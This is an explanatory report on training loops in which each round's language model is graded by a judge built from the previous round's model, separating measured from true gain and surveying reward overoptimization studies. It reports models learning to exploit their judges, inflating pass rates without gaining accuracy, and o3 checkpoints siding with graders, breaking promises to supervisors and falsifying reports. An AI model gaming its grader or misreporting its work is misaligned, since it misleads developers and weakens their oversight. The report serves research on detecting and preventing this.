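# Measured and true improvement when each training round is judged by the previous round's model

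## The training loop and the two kinds of improvement

Developers of large language models usually improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, its answers are scored, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more likely. For arithmetic or code, the score can come from an answer key or a test suite. Essays, long proofs and advice have no such easy check, and paying people to grade every answer is slow. A model can do the grading instead. If the grader comes from the same line of models as the one in training, each improved model can grade the next, and the process can run for many rounds with little human labor.

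The grader's scores can then improve, and so can whatever the developers wanted the model to get better at. The developers see the scores, but they often cannot see the other improvement, because they used a model as grader for lack of an easy way to check it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), makes the evaluator part of its definition of self-improvement. A system improves itself when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better".

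### One round of training

Call the model as it stands after round t the policy, π_t. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is any rule for choosing actions. Call the evaluator in round t the judge, J_t, and the starting model π_0. Round t then runs like this:

1. The developers build J_t from the previous policy, π_(t−1). In the simplest case they copy its weights and prompt the copy to grade answers.
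2. The policy in training, which begins the round as π_(t−1), writes several answers to each of many questions.
3. J_t scores the answers, or compares them in pairs.
4. The training algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. Steps 2 to 4 may repeat many times.
5. The result is π_t, and the developers build J_(t+1) from it.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the round in nearly these terms, with one set of weights both answering and grading. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) scores an answer without a written verdict, using the logarithm of the probability that the model from the start of the round assigns to it. Training then favors answers that were already likely under that model, so it favors correct answers only to the extent that likely answers tend to be correct.

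A clear recent example is *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. For each question, the model writes eight separate chains of reasoning. A frozen copy of the model, which can also access the recording, compares each chain with the other seven and gives it 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Every 200 training steps, the current model replaces the frozen copy if it is at least as accurate on a batch of training questions. The reward also includes a point for a correct final answer, checked against an answer key, so the loop does not depend only on the model's own judgments.

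Fan and colleagues tested the trained model on benchmarks that share no data with the training set. It scored 76.1 percent on MMAU test-mini, against 74.6 for a system with the same base model and training data but no self-judging. On MMSU, the margin was only 0.4 points. The improvement looks real but mostly small, and this loop is more protected than many because it has an answer key and a guarded handover.

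### Forms of the loop

The judge can be built from the previous round's policy in several ways. One is to amplify the policy, which means making a slower, stronger system from it by giving it time, tools or many copies.

| Form | What supplies the score in round t | Does the judge change during the round? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | A copy of π_(t−1) | No |
| One model in both roles | The model in training | Yes, with every update |
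| Amplified last policy | π_(t−1) with extra time, tools or copies | Usually not |
| Refitted reward model | A separate scoring model, retrained on judgments of π_(t−1)'s answers | No |
| Last policy as opponent | A comparison with π_(t−1)'s answers | No |

The largest published example of one model both answering and grading is probably DeepSeek's, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped its separate reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The model in training grades the answers itself using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answering. The process also uses a small set of human annotations.

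When the judge and generator share weights, training the generator also changes the judge, whereas a frozen copy stays the same. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) compared shared and frozen judges in image generators that score their own pictures. They set aside pairs of good and bad images before training and had the judge rescore the same pairs throughout. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the frozen judge stayed at 0.812 while the shared judge fell to 0.630, even though it had not been trained to grade differently. A "round" in the sense above is hard to define for a system with shared weights, and the safest reading is that every update starts a new one.

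DeepSeek's earlier mathematics model is an example of the amplified form. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) needed to grade new proofs that had become too hard for their verifier, a model that looks for errors in proofs, to grade in a single reading. They ran the verifier many times on each proof, then ran further checks on whether the errors it reported were real. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no reading found a genuine error, it got full marks. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to human experts. The team used these grades to train the next verifier, which also started from a checkpoint of the previous iteration's model. In the last two iterations, this procedure completely replaced human grading.

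Refitting the reward model is the older practice. Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback collect fresh preferences on the current policy's outputs because, as Chen and Pan note, a reward model fitted to earlier outputs fits the new ones poorly. *VeriFine* (2026), a paper on reasoning for robots, describes a variant in which people label difficult outputs from the newly updated policy and the developers refine the judge on those labels.

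In the last form, π_(t−1) is the baseline to beat, and the judgment may come from another source. Chen, Wang and Qu put SPIN, which fine-tunes a model against its own previous iteration, in this category.

### Where the idea comes from

The scheme goes back to Paul Christiano's work on how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give a human expert H several copies of the current agent X as assistants. H splits a question into subquestions, the copies answer those, and H combines their answers into a final one. The team, written Amplify^H(X), is slower than X and should be somewhat better. X learns from the team, copies of the improved X then make a better team, and the cycle repeats.

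The learning step can take two forms. In the 2018 experiments, X learned to predict the team's answers. For many important applications, however, Christiano and colleagues expected to learn a reward function from the team and train X to maximize it. This second form is the loop described above, with the amplified previous agent as J_t.

This plan depends on amplification. An agent that learns only from a judge's scores has no obvious way to become much better than the judge at what the judge must assess, so a chain of plain copies might stall or decay. Giving each judge extra time and extra copies is supposed to make it better than the agent it came from. The expense can be tolerable. If the amplified judge costs a thousand times as much to run as the agent, but training uses it only once per ten thousand runs of the agent, it adds 10 percent to the running cost. Developers can save more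 by replacing the sequence with a single agent that trains while also serving inside its own judge. But this setup can have stable states in which the agent manipulates the reward and the manipulated reward favors manipulation. One remedy is to use an older copy of the agent as the judge.

The goal in this scheme is implicit in how H divides questions and combines the replies, with no outside measure of a good answer. The experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program took the place of the human. Because these problems have computable answers, the researchers could check X's answers against the correct ones. X learned the problems with at most a modest slowdown compared with training on correct answers. Checking against correct answers is not possible for the tasks that motivated the scheme.

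Language models later made it possible to run each round without a human. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had each model grade its own answers and trained the next model on those grades.

### True objective, judge error and gain

Let U be the true objective: what the developers want, such as correct answers, whether or not anyone can measure it cheaply. U(π) is the average true value of the answers that policy π gives to some fixed set of questions, and J_t(π) is the average score that judge J_t gives those same answers. With both on one scale from 0 to 1, the judge error is

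e_t(π) = J_t(π) − U(π).

A positive error means that the judge overrates the policy. Two kinds of improvement follow. The measured gain in round t is the improvement according to that round's judge, and the true gain is the improvement on the true objective:

M_t = J_t(π_t) − J_t(π_(t−1))

G_t = U(π_t) − U(π_(t−1))

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for coding agents that write their own tests, using one symbol for the score from those tests and another for performance in deployment.

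Because the two improvements must be on a common scale, developers have to convert a log-probability into a share of correct answers before e_t means anything. Comparisons within a group have a different defect. In a scheme like the one in *AudioRSI*, every win for one line of reasoning is a loss for another, so as long as the verdicts do not depend on the order of presentation, the average score in each group is always 0.5, however good or bad the model becomes. To get a measured gain from such a judge, the developers have to let it compare the new policy's answers with the old policy's.

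The relation between the two gains takes only a few lines. Since J_t(π) = U(π) + e_t(π),

M_t = [U(π_t) + e_t(π_t)] − [U(π_(t−1)) + e_t(π_(t−1))]

M_t = G_t + [e_t(π_t) − e_t(π_(t−1))]

and therefore

G_t = M_t − [e_t(π_t) − e_t(π_(t−1))].

The true gain is the measured gain minus the change in the judge's error between the old policy and the new one. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any judge and any training method.

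In the theory of learning and decision-making, regret is how far a policy falls short of a stated benchmark. If the true objective U is the measure, the regret of π against a benchmark B is U(B) − U(π). A policy worth 0.57 has a regret of 0.23 against a benchmark worth 0.80, and zero regret against a predecessor also worth 0.57. Theorists often add up regret over many decisions or rounds, but the total still depends on the benchmark and on whether the shortfall is measured by U or by some judge's score. A self-derived benchmark B_t, which the system derives from its own earlier policy, can itself be poor.

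### Adding up the rounds

Suppose first that one judge J, with error e, scores every round. The new policy in one round is the old policy in the next, so each intermediate error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over T rounds everything in the middle cancels (mathematicians say that the sum telescopes):

G_1 + … + G_T = M_1 + … + M_T − [e(π_T) − e(π_0)].

Only the errors on the first and last policies remain. If the judge is off by at most 0.05 on each of these policies, the total measured gain is off by at most 0.10, regardless of the number of rounds.

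When each round has a new judge, the errors no longer cancel. Round 1 adds the first judge's error on π_1 to the total measured gain, and round 2 subtracts the second judge's error on π_1, which may be different. Even if every judge is within 0.05 of the truth, each round can add as much as 0.10 of false gain. Over ten rounds, the false gain can reach 1.0, the full length of the scale.

Here is an example with three rounds. The true values of π_0 to π_3 are 0.50, 0.56, 0.57 and 0.57.

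| Round | True value, old and new | Judge's score, old and new | Judge error, old and new | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.56 | 0.55, 0.65 | 0.05, 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.04, 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.05, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The model improved in the first round, barely changed in the second and did not change in the third, but a developer who watches only the measured gains sees steady progress of 0.10 a round.

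The judges' scores alone reveal part of the discrepancy. The first judge gave π_1 a score of 0.65, and the second gave the same policy 0.60. At the next handover, the score of π_2 dropped from 0.70 to 0.62. Adding the three measured gains leaves out these two drops, which total 0.13. Including them brings the total gain to 0.17, which is also the last judge's score for π_3 minus the first judge's score for π_0. The remaining 0.10 is the difference between the last judge's error on π_3 (0.15) and the first judge's error on π_0 (0.05), and no comparison among the judges' scores can reveal it. Rescoring each policy with both the outgoing and the incoming judge takes little compute and is worth doing, but agreement between them is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because both may overrate the policy by the same amount.

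### When to trust a measured gain

The measured gain equals the true gain when the judge's error is the same on the old policy and the new one, and is close to it when the errors are similar, however large they are. For example, if a judge overrates both policies by 0.20, the measured gain is exactly right. If it underrates the old policy by 0.05 and overrates the new one by 0.05, its errors are much smaller, but the measured gain is 0.10 when the true gain is zero.

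A judge can rank two policies correctly without measuring the gain between them accurately. If a judge's score is always 0.40 plus half the true value, it gives π_0 in the example a score of 0.65 when the true value is 0.50, and π_1 a score of 0.68 when the true value is 0.56. The reported gain is half the true gain, but this judge will rank any two policies correctly. When the new policy is truly better, a judge scores it higher unless the judge's error (score minus true value) falls by at least the true gain from the old policy to the new one. A correct ranking does not make the reported gain reliable, since in the second round of the example the judge correctly scored π_2 above π_1 but overstated the difference tenfold.

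A judge's accuracy on a standard test is thus weak evidence about measured gain. The test uses a fixed set of answers, while the identity depends on the judge's errors on two particular policies, one of which does not exist until the round is over. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several earlier results in which a judge's accuracy on static tests was a poor predictor of how well it worked for training a policy. In the paper's own experiments, judges taken from partway through their training sometimes worked better than the finished ones.

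Zhu and colleagues measure something closer to what is needed. Their "self-reward fidelity" is the agreement between the model's grades and a reference grader's on answers that the current model produces. The reference grader is GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, so its grades are a proxy for U. In a safety-training run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fidelity began at 84.8 percent. The judge disagreed with GPT-5 on about one answer in seven, but it was still good enough for the share of good answers to rise from 89.9 to 92.2 percent over three rounds.

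When the researchers flipped some of the judge's correct grades, lowering initial fidelity to 72.1 percent, the share of good answers dropped by 13.3 points over three rounds. The bad grades directly caused very little of this drop. After the first update, quality fell by 12.8 points with the judge changing along with the policy, but by only 0.1 points in a control run that had the same first update and then kept the judge frozen.

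Fidelity in this sense still gives only one of the two error terms in the identity. It measures a model's error in grading its own answers, which is the error of the next round's judge on the policy it came from, e_(t+1)(π_t). The other term, e_(t+1)(π_(t+1)), is that judge's error on the policy it goes on to train. Measuring it requires keeping the old judge and checking its grades on the new policy's answers.

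## How training exploits the judge's mistakes

Training a policy on a judge's scores usually increases how much the judge overrates that policy. This can happen even if the judge starts with no bias. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they score high because they are good or because the judge made a mistake in their favor.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

The effect appears without any training if a model writes 16 answers to a question and the judge picks the one it scores highest. This procedure, best-of-n sampling, is a simple stand-in for a training round.

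Suppose the answers' true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The judge's error has the same spread and an average of zero, and it is independent of quality, so a bad answer is as likely as a good one to be overrated. Each score is quality plus error. Because the variances of independent quantities add, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 answers scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 units above average.

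The measured gain is 2.5 units, but the true gain in quality averages only 1.25. The other 1.25 units come from the judge's error, even though its expected error on a randomly chosen answer is zero. The split is even because quality and error have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way. A perfect judge would have found an answer 1.77 units better than average.

If the spreads differ, quality's share of the winner's lead is Var(U) / [Var(U) + Var(e)], as Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). With 16 candidates and a quality variance of 1, this gives:

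| Variance of judge error | Winner's score above average | Winner's quality above average | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

Training with the noisiest judge produces the largest measured gain but the smallest true gain. A developer who chose the judge whose scores rose fastest would therefore choose the wrong one.

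The Price equation from evolutionary biology describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, which works on whole populations of answers. The equation relates the change in a trait's average to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to training, with reward in place of reproductive success. In a toy experiment, the reward depended only on a hidden quality, and the possible answers had a second trait that was correlated with that quality. The second trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

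Judge error is a trait of this kind, but it is more strongly linked to reward because it is part of the score. If the error is independent of quality, its covariance with the score equals its own variance, which is positive for any imperfect judge. The toy experiment also suggests that a trait no answer shows cannot spread, so training first exploits the mistakes that the policy's existing answers trigger.

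### When more selection makes the answers worse

In the example with normal distributions, choosing from more candidates always gives better answers. With 1,000 candidates instead of 16, the winner scores 4.6 units above average but is actually 2.3 units better than average, so half of the measured gain is still false.

Real judges can behave worse than this. Gao and colleagues studied reward models, models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers treated the preferences of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those preferences. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked its scores from both reward models. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

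They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true score under best-of-n sampling followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly exploitation overtakes it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d) fitted better. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the damage. A larger policy exploited the judge no more than a smaller one, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

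Independent normal noise cannot produce such a peak, because under that noise the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attributed the peak mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even after it stops helping.

Rare, enormous errors are another possible cause. Suppose a judge scores answers perfectly except for one in a thousand, where its errors are huge and vary widely. Among 16 candidates, there is less than a 2 percent chance of including such an answer, and otherwise the judge picks the best one. Among 10,000 candidates, there are about ten such answers, and the judge picks the one it overrates most. That answer is only average in quality, so the choice is no better than a random pick.

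A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Developers can select answers by keeping only those that score above a threshold. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that, as the threshold rises without limit, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to the average of all answers if the judge's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. They also proved that average quality grows without limit if the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit.

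Developers often try to limit exploitation by penalizing KL divergence from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. If a policy produces answers scoring above t in a fraction c/t of cases, it can raise its average score by about c. As t grows, these answers become so rare that the KL penalty shrinks toward zero, but the gain in average score remains.

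Their tests suggest that this was not yet happening with ordinary reward models. The scores that one open reward model gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 1.8. A judge whose scores must lie between 0 and 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors.

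Even when a judge's errors have thin tails, extreme selection can fail to improve answers if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one unit of average. This judge is unbiased at every level of quality. But a score of 8 is far more likely to come from a middling answer with a large error than from an answer 8 units above average, so under extreme selection the selected answers are again only average. The researchers think some dependence between error and quality explains the decline Gao and colleagues saw.

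The amount of information in the judge also limits the true gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper bound on it for a simplified model of preference training:

true gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

In this formula, σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With σ and p both equal to 1, the limit set by the data is 4.2 units for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2 units for 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only a quarter. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit and may just exploit errors.

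In experiments that treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true quality, a scaling law of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in true gain. The theorem does not directly cover a judge built from the previous policy, since that judge draws on everything the model has learned. But a similar limit probably applies to a loop that gets no outside information in later rounds.

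### Fresh errors and inherited errors

Training over several rounds roughly adds up the effects of successive judges' scores, so the judges' errors partly cancel if each judge makes fresh, independent errors instead of repeating the last judge's. Suppose that the 16 candidates are 16 ways of answering a certain kind of question, and that each round's judge scores all of them again. With independent errors, the candidate with the best average score is about 1.44 units better than average after two rounds, compared with 1.25 after one. After four rounds it is 1.58 units better, and after very many it approaches the 1.77 that a perfect judge would achieve.

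If every judge makes exactly the same errors, the same candidate wins each time and its true quality stays at 1.25, however many rounds the developers run. Rescoring the winner does not reveal the overestimate, because the new judge gives it 2.5 again, whereas a judge with independent errors would give it 1.25 on average. Judges built from successive policies fall between these two cases, depending on how many errors they share.

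Even fresh errors do not cancel completely, because each round also produces new kinds of answer that only the current judge has scored. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the reward model k times during reinforcement learning, each time with one trained on fresh human feedback, raises the final true score by βd log k if their formula holds within every round. Replacing the model reduces the harm from answers that have drifted away from the judge's training data, but it does not change the α term, which includes the loss from selecting on noise. They did not test this calculation, and there is less reason to expect the benefit in a loop without fresh human feedback.

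### Judges that accept or reject

Many judges simply accept or reject each answer. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and m its false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). The judge passes a fraction 1 − m of the correct answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting a from both sides gives

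pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am.

The left side is the judge error e_t(π) when the true objective is a correct answer. Since f is at most 1 and m is at least 0, the gap is at most 1 − a. A judge can therefore overstate the performance of a policy that is right 20 percent of the time by at most 80 percentage points, and that of a policy that is right 95 percent of the time by at most 5.

If training does not change accuracy, it can raise the pass rate only by getting the judge to accept more of the wrong answers or reject fewer of the correct ones. Most judges already accept nearly all correct answers, so the increase would come mainly from a higher false-positive rate.

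### A rising pass rate with no gain in accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far training can exploit the judge's mistakes. The experiment used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without an answer key. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones.

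Zhou tested whether the model was really improving by comparing its final answers with the correct answers to 1,319 test questions. This comparison served as an anchor, a check against the truth that is hidden from both the judge and the training process. Zhou also required a terse answer format and turned off the model's usual reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20 percent and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

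Over three runs with different random seeds, the average pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In the run Zhou reports in most detail, the judge accepted about 96 percent of correct answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65.1 to 90.6 percent. By the end, a correct answer was only 6 percentage points more likely to pass than a wrong one, so the reward carried almost no information about correctness. When training was extended to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy did not clearly change.

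To check whether a more lenient judge explained these figures, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge grade the new answers to a subset of 128 questions. Its false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers that passed were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before, but their arithmetic was wrong.

A control run used the same data and algorithm but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. When the judge's verdicts were the reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat. The comparison is strong evidence that optimizing against the judge inflated the pass rate. It is weaker evidence about how much a model can truly gain from judging itself, because even training with the answer key raised accuracy by only 0.03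 in this format.

The new mistakes also fooled judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The Llama judge's false-positive rate rose by only 9 points, against 26 for the model's own judge, so some of the mistakes that training exploited were probably specific to Qwen. But many were not, and a panel that accepted an answer only when all three judges did still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. When this panel supplied the training reward, its false-positive rate rose from 41 to 73 percent with no change in accuracy, and the share of wrong answers accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose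 from 56 to 85 percent.

Earlier results on ensembles had been more encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, the true score did not decline under either rule with up to 12,500 candidates. With reinforcement learning, preventing a decline also required a small KL penalty.

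Taking the lowest score works if at least one judge doesn't make the mistake. Coste and colleagues' results suggest that this was usually true of their five reward models, which made somewhat different errors because of random differences between them. In Zhou's experiment, however, training produced answers that every judge on the panel overrated.

### How far the result carries over

The gap was much smaller when the policy was more accurate, as the bound requires. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was 83.6 percent at the start and the gap after training was 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the starting accuracy was 89.3 percent and the judge slightly underrated the model. But a poor judge can still produce a small gap. In the run with reasoning, the judge accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers, and the gap was small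 because the model gave few wrong answers. Developers worried about rare but serious mistakes should look at the judge's false-positive rate as well as the gap.

Zhou repeated the main experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 while accuracy stayed near 0.24. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor the false-positive rate rose. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether a short run leads the policy to exploit the judge's weaknesses seems to depend on chance. A smaller test with a Llama model showed a weaker effect, probably because its judge accepted only 13 percent of wrong answers at the start.

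Selection alone had a similar effect on code. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and the same model chose among them. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 raised the judge's pass rate from about 0.47 to 0.88, but the share of chosen programs that passed hidden unit tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. About a twentieth of the measured gain was real, compared with half in the example with normal distributions.

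These results come mainly from grade-school mathematics, over two to five rounds, with reasoning deliberately suppressed. A large gap also appeared in the code experiment, where reasoning was not suppressed, but that experiment involved no training. It is still unknown whether long training on harder tasks would produce gaps of the same size.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer when in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent, even though the judge was the same model and could still see the policy's answer.

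This works because a judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7 percent. Under the earlier instruction the false-positive rate was 71.9 percent, so the judge must have skipped the calculation or let the answer it was shown influence the result.

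A stricter version hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem itself. When Zhou used its verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented false gains, but accuracy still hardly changed.

The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. On the code task with 16 candidates, committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. It increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

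In the mathematics experiment, the judge could solve 93 percent of the problems, while the policy solved about 20 percent with its reasoning suppressed. A plain copy of the previous policy would normally have no such advantage, although an amplified copy might. The method also needs final answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and advice.

### Real improvement followed by collapse

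Training against a judge can also produce large true gains before exploitation begins. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training, on GSM8K. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" The evaluator was the model being trained, so it changed during training, and it did not see the answer key.

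Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, nearly as fast as in a run rewarded using the answer key. This is a large true gain from a model's own judgments. Much of the gain probably came from ability the model already had but did not use reliably, since the closely related model in Zhou's experiment could solve 93 percent of such problems.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Accuracy also peaked and then fell with two frozen evaluators from other model families, so this kind of failure can occur even when the judge doesn't change.

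The variance formula from the 16-candidate example suggests why the failure came late. At first, some answers are correct and others wrong, so differences in quality explain much of the difference in reward. Once nearly all the answers are correct, quality varies little. The judge still gives some correct answers a higher probability of "Yes" than others, and because those differences are pure judge error, further training selects mostly for error. High accuracy doesn't limit the damage permanently, because the maximum gap of 1 − a grows again as soon as accuracy starts to fall.

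Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Coste and colleagues likewise found that a plain average could fail when the preference data contained wrong labels, because one evaluator that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average.

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped much more. Rentschler and Roberts showed it the true answer on a fraction of the training questions. Accuracy remained stable in extended training when that fraction was 10 percent, and declined only slightly when it was 1 percent. A writing style that gets any answer approved no longer works on every question, and the policy's input doesn't indicate which questions the evaluator has answers to. The logarithm may strengthen the effect, since a confident "No" from the evaluator lowers the reward far more than a slightly more confident "Yes" raises it.

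One percent is a small amount, but the result comes from one model on one set of easy problems with clear answers. These labels also can't serve as an anchor, because the evaluator sees them and they affect the reward, so developers would still need separate questions to check whether the method was working.

### Learning to please the grader

In all of these experiments, training could find the judge's mistakes by trial and error. A model that had learned to predict what its grader rewards could find those mistakes more directly. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable models would one day manipulate their reward models, and warned that the formulas in their paper might then fail.

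*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning pushes models in this direction. In the paper's terms, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes this from reward hacking, a particular way of getting a high score. For example, a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader.

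When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model's ordinary behavior cannot show whether it is seeking reward. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then tended to write in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader over users. The same method can test whether a model sides with the grader over the developer.

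The test covered four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Preferences among those other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uneven on the other two.

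In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then complete a task that required it. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. At a late checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 87 percent of the time and the second 9 percent. At an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87 percent, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in an evaluation where the model could falsify reports.

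The researchers also checked the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

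The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The document training might also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not detect. They checked several other explanations for the trend, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and none accounted for it.

Højmark and colleagues did not study a loop in which the grader is the previous policy. In such a loop, the policy starts out as a copy or near-copy of its grader, which could make the grader's verdicts unusually easy to predict.

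## Errors that the judge and the policy share

A judge built from the previous policy begins the round with that policy's mistakes. If the policy wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, a copy of it will probably accept answers that call the drug safe. The judge therefore errs before training begins, whereas in Zhou's experiment training had to produce wrong answers that looked right to the judge. In this report, a false belief is a wrong answer that a model consistently gives when asked and accepts when grading.

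Suppose a policy answers 80 percent of questions correctly and its judge accepts every correct answer. The measured score is 84 percent if the judge also accepts a fifth of the wrong answers, and 96 percent if it accepts four fifths of them. A developer who replaced an unrelated judge with one closely related to the policy could therefore see the score rise by 12 points with no change in the policy.

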